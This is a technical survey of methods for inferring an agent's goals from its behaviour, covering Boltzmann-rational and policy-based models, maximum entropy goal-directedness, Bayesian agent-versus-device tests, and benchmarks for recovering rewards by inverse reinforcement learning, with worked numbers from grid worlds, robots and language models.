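Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. If the observer knows the commuter's reward function, the Boltzmann-rational model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a whole policy π with probability proportional to exp(β × J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected return, and then stick to it. They combine this with a starting distribution that can favour policies with little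 randomness. After four days of route A, their model predicts route A on the fifth day.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the Boltzmann-rational model and the policy-based model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy-based model did almost as well as a network trained on other recordings of human play. They conclude that an observer cannot infer the right reward from behaviour using a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known.

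Their data came from people, so the result doesn't measure the fit to trained networks. But networks can be expected to repeat mistakes, because a network with frozen weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and usually a similar output for similar inputs. Suppose a deterministic network's goal favors going right at one fork, but it has wrongly learned to go left there. At β = 4 and a value gap of 1, going left once lowers the true goal's log-likelihood by 4 nats relative to going right. After ten visits the reduction is 40 nats, because the Boltzmann-rational model treats the network's single fault as ten independent errors.

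For a network without randomness, the observer can avoid this by counting each distinct state once. Similar states are harder, because the observer has to decide which of them are affected by the same fault. The policy-based model handles this in principle, but Laidlaw and Dragan had to train a generative network to approximate the distribution over policies. They did this for one known reward in each environment, whereas an observer inferring a goal would need such a distribution for every candidate reward.

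### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned the question of fit into a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better a utility function predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. For a policy π and a utility function U, the score is

MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π_β is the maximum causal entropy policy for U with β = 1/α, and n is the number of actions. The average covers the states and actions the agent itself produces, and the sum runs over all decisions in an episode.

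For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model also predicts 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between two directions gives log(1/2) = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the definition allows a negative β. The score therefore measures how strongly behaviour depends on the cheese, and the sign of β shows whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

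The algorithm finds β by gradient ascent, much as maximum entropy IRL finds its weights. The slope of the predictive score at any β equals the agent's average utility minus the model policy's, and the score has a single peak, so β is easy to fit when the utility function is known.

Every agent's score is zero at β = 0, and the slope depends on the agent only through its average utility. Two agents with the same average utility in the same environment therefore get the same score for that utility function, however differently they distribute their mistakes. For example, an agent that loses a little at every step scores the same as one that plays perfectly apart from rare disasters, if their average utilities match. The score alone therefore does not show whether an agent's mistakes follow the maximum causal entropy pattern.

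MacDermott and colleagues tried the score in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right corner, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere, and wind pushes the agent one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. In the first experiment, they varied the error rate ε of epsilon-greedy policies. They scored each policy twice, once with the environment's real reward and once with the best-fitting utility function over states that a neural network found.

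| Error rate ε | Score with the real reward | Score with a learned utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as the policy becomes more random, as MacDermott and colleagues expected. The gap between the columns matters more for inferring goals. At ε = 0.1, the learned function predicts an average episode 23.7 nats better than the real reward does, or odds of about 20 billion to 1 in favour of the wrong goal. MacDermott and colleagues don't analyse this gap. The explanation is probably the same as in the three-action example, since an epsilon-greedy agent steps towards the cliff as readily as it makes a harmless mistake. Under the real reward, a low β makes the falls plausible but worsens the other predictions. A learned function can avoid this conflict by penalising the cliff less.

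In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used optimal policies and varied the size of the goal region from one square to as many as four along the top row and the right-hand column.

| Length of goal region | Score with the real reward | Score with a learned utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a single goal square, the real reward fits best. The learned function should fit about as well, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search for it can get stuck, so the right-hand column gives only lower bounds. With longer goal regions, the real reward fits much worse, while the learned function's fit hardly changes. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal region. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this exactly, but the real reward also predicts visits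 to the rest of the region.

Suppose, as a simpler case, that squares A and B are equally close and equally rewarding, and the agent always goes to A. The goal "A or B" predicts each with probability one half and scores zero, while the goal "A" predicts every choice and scores 0.69. For the longest region in CliffWorld, the narrower goal's advantage is 16.5 nats per episode, or odds of about 15 million to 1. This happens because the model wrongly assumes that the agent varies its choice among options that are equally good or nearly so, when a policy without randomness always makes the same choice. Mistakes by the agent cannot explain the advantage, because the agent is optimal for the real reward.

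Arghal and colleagues found a milder form of this in their language model. In grids with two equally short paths, the language model took the path with a useless key in about two thirds of runs, whereas a model that considers only the goal would predict half.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if an agent's decisions can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the best utility function over those variables scores at least as high as the best one over the target. An agent that pursues an outcome next week therefore looks at least as strongly directed at the state of the world tomorrow. This lets researchers detect goal-directed behaviour without following an agent indefinitely, but they cannot tell from a high score whether they have found a final goal or a step towards it.

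The most serious limitation is that the score depends on the choice of variables. If the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for "wanting" to do what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. If observers leave out the variable that the agent cares about, the score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating the score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and a low score does not establish that the agent has no goal.

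The score also depends on which situations the agent encounters. Two policies that differ only in the first step can get very different scores if that step leads them to different parts of the environment. A utility function may fit well only in familiar situations, as in CoinRun. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the score after deliberate changes to the environment, but leave this to future work. Computing the score requires running other policies in the environment and may be infeasible in complex environments. MacDermott and colleagues computed the CliffWorld policies instead of training networks, so their results do not establish how well the model fits a network's mistakes.

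### Recent measurements on trained agents

A direct test would fit each rationality model's parameters to a deep reinforcement learning agent's actions in some states of an environment with known action values, then compare the probabilities the models assign to the agent's actions in other states. Such tests are rare. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 instead measure lost value, choices between objects, or performance relative to ability.

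Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied DQN agents in two small grid environments, Taxi and Cliff Walking. For each action, they define a loss as the value of the best action minus the value of the one taken, and add up the losses over an episode. This loss is half of what an observer needs for the Boltzmann-rational model, under which

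log P(a | s) = log P(best action | s) − β × loss

The other half is the probability of the best action, which depends on the values of all the alternatives. An observer also can't tell from a total loss whether mistakes that lose more value are rarer than those that lose less, as the model requires. Qian and colleagues found that, by their measure, agents became less rational when the environment changed between training and deployment. An observer who fits β in the training environment may therefore overestimate the agent's reliability in a new one. Training in randomly varied environments helped, as did standard methods for keeping networks simple.

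For agents trained with PPO, the closest evidence concerns outcomes rather than single steps. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used Boltzmann scores to correctly predict the preferred object in 89.7% of held-out pairs.

Okcu and colleagues fitted a Boltzmann model to the individual moves of a language model, gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a fixed 9 × 9 grid, and the data covered 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. In the Boltzmann model, each position's value is a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal activations, and each move's probability is proportional to exp(β × value of the next position). They set β to 1, which matters little because the weights can rescale the values. In states left out of the fitting, the Boltzmann model's top prediction matched the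 agent's action 45.2% of the time. When the agent had to choose an action before any reasoning, the match rate was 29.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four moves.

These figures depend on the features as well as the rationality model, because poor value estimates would also produce poor predictions. To check the features, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same model to a planner's optimal moves and recovered much more of their structure. The features do carry useful information about the task, and at least part of the misfit seems to come from how the language model chooses. The figures show how often the top prediction was right, not how much probability the fitted model gave to each action, so an observer cannot use them to estimate how misleading a posterior would be.

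Noisy-rationality models may also fit poorly because they assume the agent knows what state it is in. Okcu and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations, to estimate where the agent "believed" it was. They then measured how much less inferred value the agent's action had than the best action for that estimated belief. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, so the agent's actions became more consistent with the inferred values. The probes located the agent less precisely after reasoning, so the improvement did not come from a clearer representation of its position in the activations.

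Two other measures don't assume a particular pattern of noise. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is full use. In a block-stacking task, a model that measures blocks badly will build a poor tower even with full use of its abilities, and the measure accounts for this. It requires a known task, so it can't be used to choose between candidate goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) learns the link between rewards and policies from examples. In the Taxi environment, its experiments trained 50 tables of Q-values on sparse reward functions, which are zero almost everywhere, and 50 on reward functions without that restriction. A classifier then learned to tell the two groups apart. The examples come from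 the training algorithm itself, so they include its characteristic mistakes. But the classifier identifies only the general type of reward, not the particular goal.

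## Grid-world tests of whether a system is better described as an agent or a device

A posterior over goals adds up to 1 whether or not the system has a goal. An observer who considers four goals and watches an object run in circles will still give each goal some probability, and may give one much more than the others. Before inferring which goal a system has, the observer should therefore check whether any goal predicts its behaviour better than a table listing the system's response to each input.

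Orseau and colleagues used Bayes' rule to compare two kinds of description of a system. An "agent" description gives the system a goal, while a "device" description maps its inputs directly to outputs. The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who contrasted predicting a system from its physical make-up with predicting it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

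### How the comparison works

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle can move up, down, left or right. A device has access only to its last move and what lies in the next cell in that direction (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons), which gives 4 × 6 = 24 contexts. A deterministic device has one fixed action for each context, so there are 4²⁴ such devices, or about 280 trillion.

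Orseau and colleagues average over devices instead of picking one. They assume that each context has its own unknown action probabilities and that every combination is equally likely beforehand. If the triangle has been in a context m times and took a certain action on k of those visits, the resulting mixture, or weighted average of hypotheses, gives that action a probability of (k + 1)/(m + 4) on the next visit. If the triangle always takes the same action in a context, that action's probability is therefore 1/4 on the first visit, then 2/5, 3/6 and so on, and the first six identical actions have a combined probability of 1/84.

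The agent mixture gives each of the four balloon goals a weight of one quarter. Each goal assigns a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 otherwise. The likelihood of a path under a goal assumes an epsilon-greedy agent and is averaged over all error rates. If every step has only one best action, a 20-step path that always takes it has a probability of 1/21 under its goal, and so at least 1/84 under the mixture. On open floor, two moves often tie for best, and each tie halves the probability.

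Agents and devices each start with a prior probability of one half, which cancels:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent mixture) ÷ (P(path | agent mixture) + P(path | device mixture))

### Results on six paths

Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods in nats. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 nat corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
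|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 300 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Takes a detour to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |
| Changes its target, goal switches allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
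| Same path, one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for a device |

On a sixth path, the triangle followed the walls, and the device mixture again predicted the path better. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" is a simpler account of this behavior than saying that the triangle "wants to avoid walls".

The circling path fits a device description well because the same few contexts recur. A small loop that passes through four contexts about six times each would have a log loss of 4 × ln 84 ≈ 17.7 nats under that description, close to the reported figure. Treating a balloon as the goal does not explain the loop. Random guessing among four moves would have a log loss of 25 × ln 4 ≈ 34.7 nats, so the agent mixture did worse than guessing.

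The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it produced much stronger odds for an agent than the direct path did. A longer path gives the observer more evidence, even if the system is clumsy. The posterior therefore measures how sure the observer should be that the agent mixture predicts better, but is a poor measure of how efficiently or single-mindedly a system pursues its goal.

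The comparison for the random path lacks a hypothesis that the system moves at random. Orseau and colleagues list the contexts for 99 of the moves, and uniform random guessing would give a log loss of 99 × ln 4 ≈ 137.2 nats on them, lower than either mixture's. The device mixture adds about 4.4 nats by estimating separate action probabilities in eight contexts where there is nothing to learn. If the observer added "moves at random" as a third hypothesis with the same prior, it would beat the device mixture by about 80 to 1. The 92% posterior for a device means only that the device mixture describes the path better than the agent mixture does, though both describe it poorly. Comparing both mixtures with random guessing, the baseline that MacDermott and colleagues use for their goal-directedness score, would show how poorly they fit.

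### Allowing the goal to change

On the remaining path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent's goal is assumed to be fixed, much of this path looks like a long series of errors. Orseau and colleagues therefore borrowed a switching prior from data compression, which gives the agent a probability of 1/(t + 1) of changing its goal at step t, so changes become less likely over time. Allowing for changes adds only a small penalty to the score, at most ln 41 ≈ 3.7 nats if the agent never changes its goal in 40 steps. With four goals, the penalty for a change at step 20 is about ln 21 + ln 4 ≈ 4.4 nats. On this path, the extension improved the agent mixture's score by 61.8 nats.

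With switching, the observer can also track the posterior over goals along the path. From step 3, the moves made the magenta balloon less likely, but the other three balloons remained hard to tell apart because they all lay beyond the same corridor. After the triangle turned back, its target was uncertain again until the triangle had passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

The switching prior changed the classification from device to agent, even though the path was the same. But Orseau and colleagues allowed switching only for agents. A fair comparison would also allow for a device that switches between two tables of reactions.

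### From hand-drawn paths to trained agents

Orseau and colleagues did not test a trained agent. The experimenter chooses the triangle's moves in their simulator, so there is no training reward to recover and the results can only be compared with intuition. The device class was also very limited. A device with access to only one cell ahead and one past move cannot determine its location, which makes many of the paths an agent might take hard to produce.

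Suppose that we add devices that know their position and have one unknown reaction for each cell. On a single path through 20 cells, every context is new, so this position table costs 20 × ln 4 ≈ 27.7 nats. A goal that predicts every step costs about 4.4. The comparison changes if we run a deterministic network many times from the same start. Imagine that its 20 steps include one mistake, which it repeats on every run. Like the Boltzmann-rational model, the epsilon-greedy model treats each repetition as a separate error, while the position table learns it:

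| Number of runs | Position table | Agent mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 113 | 55 |
| 35 | 181 | 183 |
| 100 | 242 | 513 |

The agent description leads by 58 nats after 10 runs, but the device description leads by 271 nats after 100 runs of the same behaviour. Counting each distinct state only once keeps the agent description ahead by about 19 nats. Moving the network to cells it has not visited is more informative, because the position table provides only guesses there, while a goal still gives definite predictions.

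Arghal and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind for a trained language model, although they compared it with an optimal planner rather than a device class. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance. A fixed table of positions and moves would fail such tests. The model also fetched a key, opened a door and reached the goal in all 100 runs of another maze. A fixed routine of key, then door, then goal would do equally well there, but it would also pick up the key when no door was in the way. In mazes like that, the model picked up the key 17% of the time, which is too low for the fixed routine and hard to explain by the goal alone.

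### When the device class includes neural networks

A trained network is a device in Orseau and colleagues' sense, since it maps inputs to action probabilities. If the device class includes the exact network, no goal-based description can predict its actions better on average. The classification then depends on how heavily the prior penalises the network's complexity.

Orseau and colleagues discuss a universal prior that includes every computable device and gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest program. Writing out a network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits, which is a penalty of about 11 million nats. If a simple goal predicts each action half a nat worse than the network's own probabilities do, the goal remains the better description for about 22 million actions, after which the list of weights is better. An observer with a few thousand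 recorded games of go would therefore favour "it wants to win", but one who can run the network indefinitely may eventually favour the weights.

The universal prior also limits the odds in favour of an agent, however purposeful the behaviour. The computable devices include programs that take a goal, plan how to reach it and act on the plan. If the planning part takes c bits, every agent hypothesis has an equivalent device with a weight only 2^c times smaller, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1. For a system that plans perfectly, the best "device" may be a planner with a goal, and the observer then learns little from the label "device".

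Orseau and colleagues suggest that a speed prior would weaken this effect. A speed prior also penalises devices for the time they take to compute their output, including any time spent planning. The agent mixture, however, incurs no such penalty for solving the Bellman equation. If every device can also be written as an agent with a suitable reward, everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose squaring the prior weight of each utility function, from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. For a goal that takes 10 bits to describe, squaring lowers the weight from about one in a thousand to one in a million. For a reward that encodes a 1,000-bit table of reactions, it adds a penalty of 1,000 bits.

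The factor of two is only an example, and the experiments use neither the universal prior nor the speed prior. The universal prior is uncomputable, and *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) shows that one version of the speed prior takes exponential time to compute and another takes doubly exponential time.

Whether every device can be described as an agent depends on which goals and beliefs the observer allows. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some combination of goal and environment. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the policy immediately makes success impossible. This is the environment the system supposedly believes it is in, and it need not resemble the real one. The wall-following triangle, for instance, might "believe" that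 it will fail forever unless it turns at each wall.

McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to Bayesian tests like that of Orseau and colleagues. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) also question whether agents and non-agents form separate classes that observers can tell apart. The theorem rules out a test based only on whether some goal fits the behaviour. It is less damaging to a test with a short list of goals and a known environment, where most behaviour fits no goal well. With an unrestricted list, the contrived goals must be as detailed as the policy itself, so the prior on complexity has to exclude them. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such goals would ever be useful explanations, but acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank explanations.

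*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs would, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. This avoids comparing predictions. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the full state. Researchers can inspect a trained network's internal states, but they still have to propose the beliefs and the goal.

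### Comparing reward-driven policies with random ones

Xu and Rivera replaced the list of goals with random rewards in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They consider three ways to generate a policy:

- Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random for each state.
- Uniform reward sampling draws a random reward for every state or transition, then finds an optimal or nearly optimal policy for it.
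- Uniform sparsity sampling does the same with a reward that is close to zero almost everywhere.

The score of a policy, G, is its probability under a more goal-directed method of generating policies divided by its probability under a less goal-directed one. Suppose an agent can stay in its room or move to the other of two rooms, and each room has a random reward. The optimal policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. Reward sampling, which draws random rewards and generates the optimal policy for them, therefore produces "settle in room A" and "settle in room B" half the time each. Policy sampling, which picks one of the four possible policies at random, produces each of them a quarter of the time, so both have G = 2. "Always stay" and "always move" are never optimal in both rooms, so reward sampling never produces them and they have G = 0.

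Counting the rewards for which a policy is optimal is infeasible in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by two methods and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having come from the more goal-directed method, Bayes' rule gives G = p/(1 − p). In the two-room example, a perfect classifier would assign "settle in room A" a probability of 2/3, which again yields G = 2.

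Xu and Rivera describe random policies as a rough counterpart of Orseau and colleagues' device mixture. However, random policy sampling gives a simple reaction rule, such as following walls, the same tiny probability as any arbitrary set of actions, while the device mixture gives the rule a much higher probability because the same reaction recurs. A high G therefore indicates that a policy looks more like the product of a reward than like random choice, but a simple reflex could also achieve a high G.

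In their first experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments with 10 states, four actions and an option to stay put in each state. They solved half of them for a random reward and gave the other half random policies. How often a policy stayed put was the most useful clue for separating policies made for sparse rewards from random ones. Reward-driven policies stayed put less often and tended to keep more states within reach. Combining several clues raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points. The classifiers could not reliably separate policies made for sparse rewards from those made for ordinary random rewards, and even the easier task became more difficult in environments with less structure.

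Xu and Rivera checked what their classifier for sparse and ordinary rewards had learned in Taxi, a 500-state game in which a driver picks up and delivers a passenger. They took policies trained on the game's real reward and changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the goal-directedness rating, but the rating stayed about the same. They concluded that the classifier was probably responding to something else, such as how often a policy stays in place, and called the Taxi results inconclusive.

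In their third experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, calculating the training loss on every token, on ten random tokens or on one. A classifier that read the models' internal activations ranked the three groups correctly, even for models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. However, training on fewer tokens gives a model less feedback per example, which is only loosely analogous to giving an agent a sparse reward. Xu and Rivera also warn that the classifier may have picked up quirks of the fine-tuning process, since all the copies came from the same model.

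Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that classifiers can find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained a second classifier to work out from a network's weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. They argue that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that their weights have no pattern in common. They acknowledge that the negative result may partly reflect the classifiers they tried. Their experiment also used raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used policies and activations. An observer who ran the networks on examples from both tasks could tell from their outputs what each had learned.

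### Dependence on the observer's frame

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits a system, and so cannot describe an objective property of the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by dividing agency into four conditions. An agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer can judge each condition only relative to a prior choice, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

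For the third condition, they give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°. We can say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20°, and we need a further principle to dismiss this goal as trivial. For the fourth, a policy that maps each state to a fixed action is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the mapping counts. A network with frozen weights can therefore pass or fail this condition depending on the definition.

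Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. Their argument does not undermine the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, who present it as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge. Two observers who choose the same goals, devices and priors will compute the same posterior from the same path. In the switching example, different choices lead to odds of a trillion to 1 for a device in one case and 700 trillion to 1 for an agent in the other.

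The boundary matters especially for trained networks. Abel and colleagues point out that an observer can draw it around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. If the generator is inside, the agent's outputs are individual moves, and the observer needs a rationality model to account for their randomness. If it is outside, the agent's outputs are the action probabilities, which are the same whenever the network receives the same input. By McGregor and colleagues' theorem, some goal and environment will therefore fit them perfectly.

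## Benchmarks: recovering a known reward from agents trained by reinforcement learning

In most tests of IRL on trained networks, researchers choose a reward function, train an expert on it by reinforcement learning, and record some of the expert's trajectories. They then run an IRL algorithm on the recordings, without giving it the reward function, and compare the reward it infers with the original. Fu and colleagues, for example, trained their experts with trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO, and gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations per task in their imitation tests. Such recordings come from real networks, unlike the hand-drawn paths in Orseau and colleagues' simulator.

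They check it in four ways, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the table, "true return" is the total reward an agent collects under the expert's training reward.

| Measure | What researchers look at | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation score | True return of the policy that the algorithm trains alongside its reward | The policy may copy the expert even if the reward is useless |
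| Reward distance | How far the inferred reward is from the true one | The answer depends on which transitions they include |
| Retraining score | True return of a fresh agent trained on the finished reward | The agent may fail because its own training failed |
| Transfer score | The same, after a change to the environment | A good result covers only the changes they tried |

### Imitating the expert's score

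The imitation score is easy to compute but weak evidence about goals. Fu and colleagues compared adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy against each other, with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL uses an ordinary discriminator, so it produces no usable reward. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum and to move three simulated robots forward.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
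|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| Adversarial IRL | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward on states only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |

GAIL imitated the experts about as well as adversarial IRL did, so a method can match an expert's score without learning anything about the expert's goal. In the third row, the reward is restricted to depend only on states, which Fu and colleagues' theory requires for a reward that transfers. This restriction halved the score on HalfCheetah, probably because HalfCheetah's reward also depends on the robot's actions, so the restricted hypothesis space excludes the true reward.

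Video games proved much harder. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, trained experts with PPO and gave adversarial IRL eight trajectories from each. An Atari screen supplies 28,224 numbers at each step, compared with 376 for the most complex simulated robot in common use, and game rewards can change abruptly when an object moves by a single pixel. In Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks with a paddle, their best variants of adversarial IRL came close to the expert. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the expert scored over 400 points, while the basic version and a policy that pressed buttons at random both scored zero. The improved versions scored some points by learning to accelerate and stay on the road, but they kept hitting other cars.

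Tucker and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the discriminator, which had too little data and memorised the expert's recordings. In Catcher, the largest improvement came from training the discriminator on samples from earlier versions of the policy as well as the current one. Results have improved considerably since then, and in 2026 Bajgar and colleagues reported near-expert performance at Pong, although this was also an imitation score.

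Some techniques raise the imitation score by giving the policy extra help. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, added the expert's own transitions to the policy's training data and used the expert's next actions to estimate values. On four simulated robots, policies with this help reached 70% of the expert's performance 2.13 to 18 times as fast as without it. A new agent trained on the finished reward would not have this help, so these scores are even weaker evidence of whether the reward is right.

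### Measuring the distance to the true reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (Wu, Ke and Wu, 2023) used both an imitation score and a reward distance. Its method assumes that the expert maximises its average reward per step, so the observer doesn't have to guess a discount factor. In imitation, the method beat two others, IQ-Learn and f-IRL, on four of five simulated robots. On Humanoid, it scored 7,379, slightly above the expert's 7,137, while IQ-Learn scored 661, well below the score its inventors had reported. The exception was Ant, where the method scored 4,053, compared with 5,460 for f-IRL and 5,783 for the expert.

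Wu and colleagues compared the inferred rewards with the true ones on Pendulum and Lunar Lander, using state-action pairs from four episodes. They measured distance as the largest error minus the smallest, and their method came closer to the true reward than IQ-Learn did. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change this distance, but the measure penalises potential shaping. For the altered corridor reward, with its potential of 5 at s1, the errors on the two steps towards the goal are 4.5 and −5. The distance is therefore 9.5, even though the agent behaves identically under both rewards. Some of the gap between the two methods may reflect how much shaping each one adds, which has no bearing on the expert's goal.

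The EPIC distance compares rewards after removing shaping. Gleave and colleagues computed it for several learned rewards in PointMaze, where a point has to get around a wall to reach a target. They also trained new agents on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They learned two of the rewards without IRL, one from direct reward labels and the other from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. In the table, scores closer to zero are better.

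| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained alongside | Fresh agent, same maze | Fresh agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From reward labels | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both versions of adversarial IRL succeeded by imitation score but failed by the other three measures. The policies trained alongside the rewards did as well as an agent trained on the true reward. But when the distances are converted back to correlations, the state-only reward has a correlation of about 0.67 with the true reward after shaping is removed, and the state-action reward has a correlation of about −0.60. An observer who took the state-action reward to be the expert's goal would have been wrong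 more often than right about which transitions the expert preferred.

These distances depend on the transitions used to compute them, which in the table come from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Gleave and colleagues showed why this matters with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real target does. On the expert's transitions alone, Mirage is only 0.00005 from the true reward, because the expert never goes near that spot. On the mixture, the distance rises to 0.40. New agents trained on Mirage scored about −30, so an observer who had checked only the expert's transitions would have missed a serious error.

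### Training a fresh agent on the recovered reward

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards learned by adversarial IRL were reasonable on the transitions made by the policy trained alongside them, but not elsewhere. That policy needs good guidance only in the states it visits at each stage of training, and the reward changes along with it. A new agent has only the final reward, and it starts by moving at random, often in states where that reward is unreliable.

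A low retraining score can also occur because the fresh agent's training failed, even when the recovered reward is right. This is unlikely in PointMaze, because the EPIC distances, which are computed without training an agent, also show that the recovered rewards were far from the true reward.

Rewards learned without IRL can fail the same test. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied only rewards learned from preference comparisons. They generated the preferences from the true reward with a Boltzmann rule, and the learning algorithm assumed the same rule, so a wrong model of how the preferences were generated cannot explain the failures.

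In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the accompanying policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran ten rounds of reward learning and trained five fresh agents on every resulting reward. Longer training improved the accompanying policy's true return but lowered that of the fresh agents. With long training, nearly all the comparisons involved good behaviour, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward therefore gave poor guidance to an untrained agent.

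A second experiment used a small world with two rooms, in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The accompanying policy rarely left that room, so the learned reward for the outer room was largely arbitrary and sometimes very high. Some fresh agents did much better than the accompanying policy, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five separately trained reward networks removed these failures, because a spurious high value in one network rarely appears in the others. The accompanying policy performed about the same with or without averaging, so its score would not have revealed the problem.

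The explanation may extend to IRL, since recordings of a well-trained expert also contain little except good behaviour. But IRL doesn't always fail. McKinney and colleagues cite work by Ni and colleagues in which new agents trained on rewards from f-IRL matched the expert.

### Changing the environment

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL to learn rewards that transfer to environments with different dynamics. Their simplest test used random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the agent earns 1 for acting in one particular state. When they let the learned reward depend only on the state, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the recovered reward still produced optimal behaviour after they replaced all the transition probabilities. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the policy it produced under the new transition probabilities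 did little better than random choice. They computed the experts in this test by soft value iteration, so the experts fit the maximum causal entropy model exactly.

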